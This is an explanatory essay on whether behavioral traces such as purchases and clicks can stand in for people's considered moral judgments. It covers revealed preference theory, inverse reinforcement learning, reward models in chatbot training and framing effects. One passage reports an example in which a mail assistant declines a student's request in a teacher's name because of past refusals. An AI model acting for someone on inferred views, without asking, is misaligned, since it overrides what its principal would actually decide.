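# Behavioral traces and considered judgments in learning human values

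## Traces, preferences and considered judgments

A computer system that acts for people needs information about what they value. This can come from records of their behavior, such as purchases, clicks, likes and posts, or from the views they reach when they think a question over. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, have worked mostly with preferences, often inferring them from behavior. Economists have done the same since the 1930s. Many philosophers and a fair number of economists doubt that behavior is enough, especially when the question is moral or political.

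A hypothetical shopper, Marta, has a supermarket loyalty card with three years of purchase records, which show that most weeks she buys the cheapest eggs, from caged hens. Her streaming service recorded that she stopped watching a documentary about factory farming after twenty minutes. On a cooking forum, she has complained about food prices a dozen times and once upvoted a post that called battery cages cruel. Parliament is now considering a ban on eggs from caged hens. What could a machine learn from these records about her view of the ban?

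These traces may reveal a good deal about Marta's view of the ban, or they may mislead. The eggs suggest that she would oppose it, and the upvote suggests that she would support it. The documentary fits either reading, since she may have stopped watching because it bored her, because it upset her too much, or because something interrupted her. Marta may also have no view yet. She may form one only when she learns how the hens live and how much the ban would add to her grocery bill, in which case no earlier record contains it.

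### Traces and preferences

A behavioral trace is a record of something a person did for some purpose other than stating a value. Marta bought the eggs to eat them. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in research with such data, counts as digital traces both what users write or upload and the logs of what they like, view or download. The main difference from a survey is that no researcher asked these users a question. A psychologist designs a questionnaire to measure one thing chosen beforehand, whereas *From traces to measures* (2024) says that a trace is often a by-product of a platform and usually has no inherent target of measurement.

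More data does not remove this problem. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, describe a system through which people donate their own platform archives to research. These archives can hold searches, viewing histories, private messages and reactions, far more than a public profile does. The researchers still regard traces as a complement to other measures rather than a substitute, because traces are "not self-interpreting". For instance, the lengths and times of messages can show how evenly two people share a conversation, but not whether the messages are supportive or hostile.

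Forum posts don't fit the definition neatly. If Marta writes a post arguing for the ban, she states a value outright, and the post is a trace only in that a server kept it. Her complaints about the price of eggs become traces in the full sense when somebody uses them to infer her view of the ban.

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices. Marta bought caged eggs when she could have bought free-range eggs at a higher price, so the observer infers that she ranks the caged eggs at their price above the free-range eggs at theirs. To infer this from her receipt, the observer also has to know which other eggs were on the shelf and assume that she chose what she wanted. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the same inference in recommender systems, whose designers often presume that the item a user is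 most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's true interests. They write that economists nearly always assume the two coincide, and they name five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times.

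A stated preference is a ranking that a person reports in words, whether or not she has thought about it. A pollster who phones Marta during dinner collects stated preferences, and so do companies that train chatbots when they show a rater two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better.

### Rawls on considered judgments

Considered judgment is a more demanding notion that comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looked for a reasonable way to decide between people's competing interests. He proposed starting with the verdicts of people who are likely to judge well, in circumstances that help them do so, and then looking for principles that would yield the same verdicts case by case.

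The judge needs only normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world, but he must know the particular facts of the case. He must be reasonable, which for Rawls means following the evidence, looking for reasons for and against, staying willing to reconsider, and trying to know his own biases well enough to allow for them. He must also have a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from experience or, failing that, from imagination. Rawls adds that a competent judge does not take his own "de facto preferences" as the measure of what those interests are worth, a condition that bears directly on shopping records.

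Rawls sets seven conditions on the judgment itself. The judge must be safe from its consequences and must not stand to gain by it, because fear and partiality get in the way of justice. The case must be an actual conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and preferably an ordinary one that people have had a chance to reflect on. The judgment must follow a careful inquiry into the facts, in which everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain of it. It must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way. Finally, it must be intuitive, meaning that the judge may think at length but may not derive the verdict from an ethical principle. Rawls wants to test principles against these verdicts, so deriving the verdicts from principles would make his argument circular.

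Marta's purchase fails most of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. She has a stake because she pays for the eggs. Nobody has presented the farmers' side or the case for the hens to her, and she may not have felt certain about anything. By stability, Rawls means agreement among many competent judges, which one shopper's three-year habit of buying the same eggs doesn't show.

That stability condition is a problem for any contested law. If a third of the competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot say, then on the 1951 account none of them has made a considered judgment, and there may be no considered judgments about the egg ban. Rawls requires less in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). There, considered judgments are those in which our moral capacities are most likely to appear "without distortion". Rawls sets aside judgments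 that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, and he presumes that the person has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. He no longer requires agreement with other judges. If we add the earlier requirement to inquire into the facts, we can define a considered judgment for a single person as a view she holds after reflection, with the relevant information and without haste, pressure or distorting self-interest.

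Such a judgment can still be wrong. Rawls's example is that competent people blame others for traits they could not have avoided, and often withdraw the blame once someone points out the rule it breaks. He later called the state a person reaches after weighing rival conceptions of justice, and either revising her judgments or keeping them, reflective equilibrium. How reliable reflection is in practice is a separate, largely empirical question.

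### Three senses of "stand in"

People who say that a trace can stand in for a judgment may mean that it *predicts* the judgment. In that case, a model with Marta's records correctly guesses her considered view of the ban more often than a baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. They may instead mean that the trace is *evidence*. Somebody who wants to know what Marta thinks then gives the receipts some weight, looks for other explanations, and reconsiders if Marta offers one. Or they may mean that the trace *replaces* the judgment, so that an official, a company or a piece of software acts on the inferred view without asking Marta.

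Beshears and colleagues treat behavior as evidence. They discuss six ways of identifying normative preferences, including making people decide actively, and each uses what consumers do to infer something about their true interests without equating the two. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, similarly treat preference judgments as informative about values but not a full account of them. They also give an example of what goes wrong when past behavior replaces judgment. A student emails a teacher to ask for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher has declined such requests before, so the digital assistant that handles the teacher's mail politely declines this one in the teacher's name. The teacher would have granted it, because this emergency was severe enough for care to outweigh the rule. A record of past refusals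 might predict many later decisions correctly and still mislead in a case where the teacher would have stopped to think.

Even when a model is trained on moral judgments, predicting them well does not settle whether it can replace human judgment. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. Delphi matched the crowd's judgment on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, granted for the sake of argument that such a model predicts well. They argued that it reproduces the opinion of the population that supplied the data, and that an average of opinions cannot replace the debate in which people form and reject moral norms. They added that a system that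 gives moral verdicts is prescriptive, whatever its builders intend.

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive and present it as a first step. They cite Rawls's 1951 paper as its theoretical framework, but the resemblance is loose. Rawls wanted verdicts on real conflicts after an inquiry into the facts, while Delphi learned from verdicts on brief descriptions without further context. Rawls also gave four reasons for accepting a principle, only one of which was that it matched existing judgments. Another was that competent judges come to accept the principle after free criticism and open discussion, which a score on unseen examples does not measure. A machine that has only Marta's grocery purchases is much further from Rawls's method than Delphi was, because it has no verdicts to learn from.

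### Why builders of AI use traces

Traces are plentiful, and a company that runs a platform collects them at almost no extra cost, while asking people is slower and more expensive. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, mentions other advantages of revealed preferences: the data is accessible to the machine, the machine can react to a situation in real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach for decades. Purchases are also expensive to fake. Marta can tell a pollster for free that she cares about hens, but to show it at the checkout she has to pay more every week. This argument is much weaker for a like or a view, which takes her only a second.

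Researchers outside the platforms can also have trouble collecting traces. Zhao and colleagues report a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those succeeded. These researchers therefore get data from a selected group, which may affect their conclusions.

Researchers often treat preferences as values even when they aren't working with behavioral traces. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Some of the papers used simulated humans on the grounds that human input was too expensive or too slow. The sample leans toward preferences because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers citing four well-known works on training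 AI with human feedback. The preferences in these papers are typically comparisons of two answers, made by human raters or other models, so the 82% doesn't measure how many researchers learn from clicks or purchases.

### Gabriel's list of targets

Gabriel's paper is the usual reference on what an AI system could align with. He distinguishes six possible targets and finds problems with each.

| Target | What the AI system does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
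|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I instruct it to do | It may take me too literally, as with King Midas and his gold |
| Expressed intentions | What I intend it to do | I may intend something irrational, misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior reveals I prefer | I may choose what harms me or others, or want little because I have learned to expect little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Reason and information are compatible with harmful ends |
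| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest, and I am still not entitled to steal |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It is unclear which values to use and who should select them |

Revealed preferences also give reliable information only about choices that people face in real life. Gabriel worries about emergencies, which are rare and morally important. The same limitation applies to laws, since Marta has never been able to choose between a country with the ban and one without it when she shops.

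To infer Marta's informed preferences, an observer also starts with her behavior, but then estimates what she would have done with better information and fewer mistakes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behavior, under revealed preferences. It suggests that methods that try to remove cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover informed preferences. A company that has only behavioral traces can therefore claim to serve people's informed preferences, provided it trusts its own account of their errors.

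The list does not include considered judgments by name. Like informed preferences, they require information and thought, but a preference concerns what Marta wants, and a perfectly informed Marta might want cheap eggs and still judge that the law should ban them. Considered judgments fit better under values, since Gabriel grants that in practice a machine can align only with somebody's beliefs about value. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. They propose defining values as criteria a person uses in choosing that are not merely instrumental, so one could ask Marta which of her choices she made by such criteria.

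Gabriel also holds that we can't work out what ought to happen just by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. This objection also applies to considered judgments, but less strongly, since Rawls's conditions exclude some of the more common causes of mistakes.

### From the record to the decision

A machine needs several inferences to get from Marta's records to a decision about the ban, and any of them can fail while the others hold. It might infer from her purchase that she prefers the cheap eggs, and from that preference that having them makes her better off, so that the ban would count as a loss to her. Or it might infer her ideology from her groceries, viewing and upvotes, perhaps because people with similar records mostly share it, and then infer her view of the ban from that ideology, though people of the same ideology may well disagree about the ban. Even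 if one of these methods gives the right answer about what Marta thinks, somebody still has to explain why a right answer entitles the machine, or its owner, to act on it without asking her.

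## How choices are turned into preferences

Economists worked out how to infer preferences from choices long before anyone tried to make a machine do it. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand based on what consumers buy, without using their feelings about it. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, his main idea is that a consumer who buys one basket of goods when another cost no more reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Samuelson added a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she has revealed a preference for basket A over basket B, she must not reveal a preference for B over A at another time.

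Suppose Marta buys only eggs and bread. Basket A holds three boxes of eggs and one loaf, and basket B holds one box of eggs and three loaves.

| | Box of eggs | Loaf | Cost of A | Cost of B | Marta buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | €4 | €2 | €14 | €10 | A |
| Week 2 | €2 | €4 | €10 | €14 | B |

These purchases violate the axiom. Each week, Marta could have bought the other week's basket and €4 of extra food for the same money, so no fixed ranking that puts more food above less can explain both purchases. The receipts don't show why she chose this way. A guest who dislikes eggs may have come to stay in the second week, or Marta may never look at prices.

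Now suppose she has only €10 a week and buys the cheaper basket both times. She satisfies the axiom, but an observer learns nothing about how she ranks A against B, because each time she could afford only the basket she bought.

Longer records allow longer contradictions, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out cycles of any length with his strong axiom. He and Samuelson assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat (1967) worked with a finite list of purchases, which is all that a loyalty card can supply. His theorem concerns cycles in which at least one rejected basket was strictly cheaper than the one bought. If the list contains no such cycle, there is a utility function, a rule that gives every basket a number, on which each purchase was the best the consumer could afford. If it does, no such function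 exists, again assuming that she prefers more to less.

To check a list, an economist looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility U(t), and a positive number λ(t) for what one more euro was worth to the consumer at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

In words, basket s can't be better than basket t by more than its extra cost was worth to her. In Marta's first week B cost €4 less than A, so U(B) − U(A) is at most −4 × λ(1), which makes A the better basket. By the same reasoning, her second week makes B the better basket, so no numbers satisfy both conditions.

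If a shopper's purchases are consistent, we can infer only that a person with some stable ranking would have bought the same things. Usually many rankings fit, and the theorem doesn't require the shopper to have consulted any of them. If Marta always spent half her money on eggs and half on bread out of habit, she would never violate the axiom, even if she had never compared two baskets. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, also point out that without the assumption that shoppers prefer more to less, every possible list of purchases fits a consumer who is indifferent between all baskets.

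The test is also easy to pass. If Marta could buy fractions of a loaf and split €14 at random each week at the prices in the table, she would violate the axiom only one time in nine. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that violations become rarer as the number of goods grows. In their example, about 82% of all possible choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three, and for a fixed number of purchases the share approaches 100% exponentially fast. A shopper violates the axiom only if she concentrates her spending on goods that were relatively cheap at another time, and most ways of dividing money among many goods spread it too evenly for that. Consistent receipts from a supermarket with thousands of products are therefore very weak evidence that a shopper has a ranking at all.

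### The noisy-choice rule

Computer scientists came to the problem from robotics, where it is hard to write down a score for how well a robot does a task such as scrambling an egg. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an algorithm searches for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain people's observed behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists had independently developed much the same mathematics in their models of choices over time.

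A reward function allows predictions about situations that nobody has observed, which a machine could not make by only copying what people do. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars and used the estimates to compute the effects of tax rates the country had never tried. Google researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. In both cases, the machine learns from a great many choices that people made about their own cars or journeys.

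People in the same situation don't always choose the same thing, so these models give each option a probability. Under the usual rule, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its utility). For two options A and B, this gives

P(A) = exp(β × u(A)) / [exp(β × u(A)) + exp(β × u(B))].

The number β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always takes the better option. Economists and computer scientists often interpret the rule differently. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the chooser always takes the option that is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything she knows. In machine learning, researchers often suppose that she makes random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. Both interpretations use the same formula, so an observer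 can't tell from Marta's choices whether she bought the occasional box of free-range eggs by mistake or for a reason.

Suppose Marta chose caged eggs in 70 of 100 orders on an app and free-range eggs in the other 30. Under the rule, the ratio of the probabilities of the two choices equals exp(β × the difference in utility). The natural logarithm of 70/30 is 0.847, so the difference in utility is 0.847/β. If β is 1, the difference is 0.847, and if β is 10, it is 0.085. Her orders determine the product of β and the difference, but neither number alone. She may strongly prefer caged eggs but choose carelessly, or slightly prefer them and choose carefully.

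The app may also have influenced her. If it always lists the caged eggs first, we can add a number b to the model for the effect of being listed first, so that β × the difference + b = 0.847. The model fits Marta's orders perfectly if she is indifferent between the eggs and b is 0.847. It fits them just as well if she prefers the free-range eggs, with β × the difference at −0.5 and b at 1.347. With ten thousand more orders from the same app, we could estimate the 70% more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of these explanations is right.

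The app's designers could shuffle the list. When the caged eggs come second, Marta would still pick them 70% of the time if she simply prefers them, 30% if only position matters, and about 14% if she prefers free-range eggs but position strongly affects her choice. Shuffling measures the effect of position, but the designers still have to assume that she doesn't care about position and might care about the price and the hens.

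Sequences of choices add another ambiguity. If Marta drives to a farm shop every Saturday for eggs, an observer can attribute her satisfaction to the eggs or to the drive. Both explanations predict the same behavior as long as the shop is open. If it closes, the first predicts that she will stay home and the second that she will keep driving. As Rawat and Rust explain more generally, an observer can move reward from one moment to another so that the changes cancel out over the sequence. The new reward function fits the old behavior exactly but gives different predictions once actions have different consequences.

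Companies that train chatbots apply the noisy-choice rule to the comparisons they collect from raters. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) divides the traditional procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into two steps. Developers first fit a model that gives each answer a score, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. For the first step, they commonly assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)], an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model. This is the rule for Marta's eggs with β set to 1, since the scores have no units. If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A, its score is 0.847 higher than B's.

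Very different states of opinion can produce that number. If the answers concern abortion, for example, all 100 raters may lean slightly toward A, or 70 may be firmly for it and 30 firmly against it. The raters may also have leaned toward the longer answer because it looked more thorough. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, has no separate scoring model but still learns from such comparisons. Smart and colleagues trace both methods to the theory of revealed preference and complain that AI researchers have largely adopted its assumptions without considering alternatives. In effect, developers treat a rater's stated preference as they would a purchase.

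### Separating goals from errors

The trouble with the first-listed eggs is an instance of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming he already knows what she would do in every situation, so he has nothing more to learn from watching her.

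Any reward function is compatible with any behavior. To prove this, imagine a planner that produces the behavior regardless of what the person wants. If Marta always buys caged eggs, she may want cheap eggs and shop competently, want hens to live well and choose wrongly every time, or want nothing and buy by reflex. A machine that tries to serve her without knowing which of these is true can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function compatible with her behavior makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

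Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't rule out the strange explanations by preferring the simplest one, as Occam's razor recommends. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Marta's behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce that behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior alone. The strange explanations come very close to this minimum, because each one needs only the program for her behavior plus a line specifying that she wants nothing, or that she wants to do exactly what she does.

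Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't even distinguish a goal from its opposite. The most sensible explanation of Marta's behavior combines a goal with a planner, which describes how she pursues it. Putting a minus sign in front of both gives an explanation in which she wants the reverse and chooses the actions that serve it worst. This second explanation predicts identical behavior and, written as a program, is barely longer.

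Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, and sometimes change their minds, about which behavior is irrational. This argument is open to doubt, and all the results about simplicity require a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. But the problem of the reversed goal remains even if the reasonable explanation is fairly simple.

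Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described the difficulty in 2015. He imagined giving a machine unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it for any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem, because a real machine would have far less information, and considered it wide open. Making a model's predictions more accurate, which is how engineers usually improve it, doesn't solve the problem. A perfect model of Marta, used to act for her, would do exactly what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better, the machine needs to know which of her actions to disregard, and more accurate predictions don't supply that. In Christiano's words, "The error model isn't an afterthought". He granted that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains,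 such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be enough for running a company or setting policy, which includes decisions like the egg ban.

People work out each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is consistent with the proof, because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and didn't learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and recommend that designers look for a small set that would be enough to infer preferences from behavior. Interpreting what Marta says also requires such an assumption, because speaking is behavior too. An observer who asks her about the ban and believes her answer assumes that she knows what she values and reports it honestly. That assumption can be false, but it seems weaker than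 assuming that every box of eggs in her basket expresses what she values.

### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the choice

Researchers routinely add assumptions to infer preferences from choices. One method in economics fixes the reward of a single action in each situation, such as buying nothing, and computes all the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit every observed choice and still give wrong predictions after a change of policy. Some assumptions are easy to defend. Economists who studied professional tennis assumed that a server wants to win the game, which let them infer from the serves what the players believed about their chances. The ambiguity also doesn't affect some predictions, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the data.

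Other researchers build particular errors into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann report that some have inferred people's goals together with biases such as short-sighted planning. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites a result that irrational behavior can make a person's goals easier to infer if the observer has the right model of the irrationality. Having the right model is hard, because somebody has to decide which behavior is an error before the model can estimate how large the error is.

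To follow the noisy-choice rule exactly, a person would already need to know the value of every option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning what is good for her. If the observer assumes only that she learns well enough for her average regret to go to zero over time, he can in general infer which action she prefers in each situation, but not how strongly she prefers it. If he also assumes the noisy-choice rule, he can bound the error in his estimate of her reward function, with the bound depending on how often she has been in each situation.

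Collecting more of the same data does not solve this problem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to an archive of any length. Suppose two possible versions of a person would leave the same kind of record but want different things done. Any method that uses only the archive is then wrong at least half the time about one of them. Marta's receipts could come from a woman who would vote for the ban after hearing the arguments, or from one who would vote against it. If the two women shop identically, thirty years of receipts are no more useful than three for telling which one Marta is.

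Observing a person in two environments can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can then recover her rewards, up to a constant, if she follows the noisy-choice rule and her actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. The proof doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the observer already knows what she would do in every situation but has no reliable model of her errors.

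Experiments on the user are another source of evidence. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who tries several options repeatedly and learns which tend to succeed. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. It then appears to her to succeed 70% of the time, so she acts exactly like an unbiased user for whom it really does succeed 70% of the time. An observer who sees only her actions can't tell which of the two she is.

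The observer can learn more by interfering. If he makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with a strong confirmation bias, who explains away evidence against what she already believes, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of forced failures is enough to tell these two users apart, provided the user is already confident in the option. The test can be useless for detecting a bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. For example, a user who overlooks some successes sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering. One drawback of their method is that the observer has to disappoint the user on purpose to find out what she wants.

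### An experiment in which choices beat instructions

None of this shows that traces are worse than words in practice. The best recent evidence for traces comes from *Should I State or Should I Show?*, in which Ellis and Huang (2026) compared people's choices with their own written instructions as guidance for an AI agent. They recruited American adults online and analyzed results from 267, after excluding six who wrote uninformative instructions and 23 who pasted text into theirs.

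Each subject first chose between two lotteries 13 times. Two of the pairs were easy, for instance because one lottery was plainly better. Five were hard, and six tested for known departures from the standard theory of choice under risk. The subject then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for her, with her 13 choices still in view. Next she decided whether an agent should receive her choices or her instructions. Finally she chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these choices to score the agents. They paid each subject a bonus from one randomly drawn decision, which could be her own or an agent's, so she had a reason to write good instructions.

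The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Ellis and Huang measured how often each agent's predictions matched the subject's choices in the new pairs.

| What the predictor had | Share of new choices matched |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
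| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, in a standard economic model instead of an AI agent | 75% |

The written instructions improved the agent's result by six percentage points over the 65% baseline, and the choices improved it by nine. The three-point difference is small but statistically clear. On average, two choices matched the written instructions if they came from the hard pairs or from the pairs that tested the standard theory. Two easy choices helped the agent less, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way. The economic model in the last row uses the noisy-choice rule, with one number for each subject's attitude to risk. Its result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent with the 13 choices.

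Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of putting a preference into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same information the subject had, they did about as well as the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" more often, where people wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. The result shows that a text can convey the information in the choices. It is weaker evidence about what the subjects could have said themselves, because Claude wrote its instructions by summarizing their choices.

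The average also hides large differences between people. The choices were the better guide for 46% of the subjects and the written instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. The choices had the largest advantage for subjects whose decisions followed patterns that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. For example, many people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, because dividing both chances by the same number, here four, should not change the preference.

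Ellis and Huang counted zero to four such reversals per subject. Among subjects with none, the two agents did about equally well. With each additional reversal, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the agent with the instructions and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects with more reversals may have more complicated preferences, which they can express through their choices without having to describe them.

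The subjects were poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that served them better, which is not significantly better than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting people decide whether a machine should rely on what they say or on records of what they do therefore doesn't ensure that they get the more accurate method.

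Ellis and Huang found similar main results when they repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, although the instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote did no better than the subjects' own. When the models had both a subject's written instructions and her record, and the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. How much weight a person's own words get relative to her record may thus depend on which company's model she uses.

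Agents were always scored on how well they predicted a further set of choices, so an agent that reproduced a subject's mistake was counted as correct. A subject who shows the Allais pattern may have a subtle attitude to risk, or she may be making an error that she would correct if it were pointed out, as some people do. The agent gets the same credit for repeating the pattern in either case. Conversely, a subject might write that she wants the higher average payment, then get nervous and choose a safer option in the new round. Her instruction counts as a bad prediction, even if it is what she would stand by on reflection. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of impatience or a wish to look good, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

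The new lotteries were also similar to the old ones. Some had stakes ten times as high, most had slightly different numbers, and the subjects decided only about their own money. A similar test might well succeed in predicting Marta's next box of eggs from her past orders, but we couldn't use any of her orders to check a prediction about the ban.

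## Framing effects and welfare defined by choice

If Marta buys caged eggs partly because her app lists them first, their place in the list is a frame, a feature of how she encounters her options that changes her choice without changing the options. Frames make it harder to infer preferences from behavior, because two observers who see the same person in different frames can reach opposite conclusions about what she wants.

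The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programs against it. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose program A. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first program, and that the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same as letting 400 die, so both groups had the same options. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently depending on the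 wording.

Frames also affect decisions about real money. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) analyzed data from a large American health care and insurance company that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up for the plan, and 49.1% did. Afterwards, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. Taken at face value, these decisions would suggest that a much larger share of new employees wanted the pension after the change, even though the employer matched contributions at the same rate under both policies.

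### Frames in online traces

Framing shapes online traces, because someone has to choose the order of every list and the default setting of every switch. List order also affects choices outside shopping. The economist Douglas Bernheim mentions in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) several studies that found voters tend to pick the candidates at the top of a ballot.

Autoplay works like the pension default. At the end of an episode, a viewer can watch the next one or stop, and autoplay determines which option requires her to act. Suppose Marta's streaming service starts a second cooking show while she is wondering whether to go to bed. If she keeps watching, her history may list the same two shows as if she had searched for the second one and pressed play. It may also list them if she fell asleep on the sofa, in which case she didn't choose anything.

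Goldin and Reck give a hypothetical example of preselected privacy settings. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data for advertising when they have to opt in, and 65% do when sharing is the default. If the company makes sharing the default and concludes that 65% of its customers like to share their data, that figure partly reflects its choice of default.

A platform can measure the effect of any frame by assigning it to users at random, just as it can measure the effect of order by shuffling a list. It learns much less by comparing people who left autoplay on with people who turned it off, since the two groups may want different things. Even a perfect experiment can't determine which frame leads to choices that better reflect what users want.

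### Ranking options only when choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge welfare by people's choices even when framing reverses some of them. They defend choice-based welfare, the view that we should learn what is better for a person from what she chooses. On their account, an economist doesn't need to know why she chose it or whether she has anything like a mental preference. Choices are a guide to welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

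The economist first describes each choice situation as a set of options plus an ancillary condition, Bernheim and Rangel's term for a frame. Examples include the order of a list, the default, the time when the person chooses, and an irrelevant number that someone has just mentioned to her.

It isn't always obvious whether a detail belongs to the option or to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision for the chooser. A red car is still red when another person picks it, so its color belongs to the option. But if software orders Marta's eggs, she doesn't see a screen with the caged eggs at the top, so list position belongs to the frame. An economist who put every detail into the description of the option would never see the same option twice, and could learn nothing from anyone's choices.

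Next he decides which situations to count. If he counts them all, option x ranks above option y only when the person never chooses y while x is available. She doesn't have to choose x every time, since she may choose a third option. One contrary purchase therefore prevents a ranking, whereas in Samuelson's theory one purchase was enough to reveal a preference.

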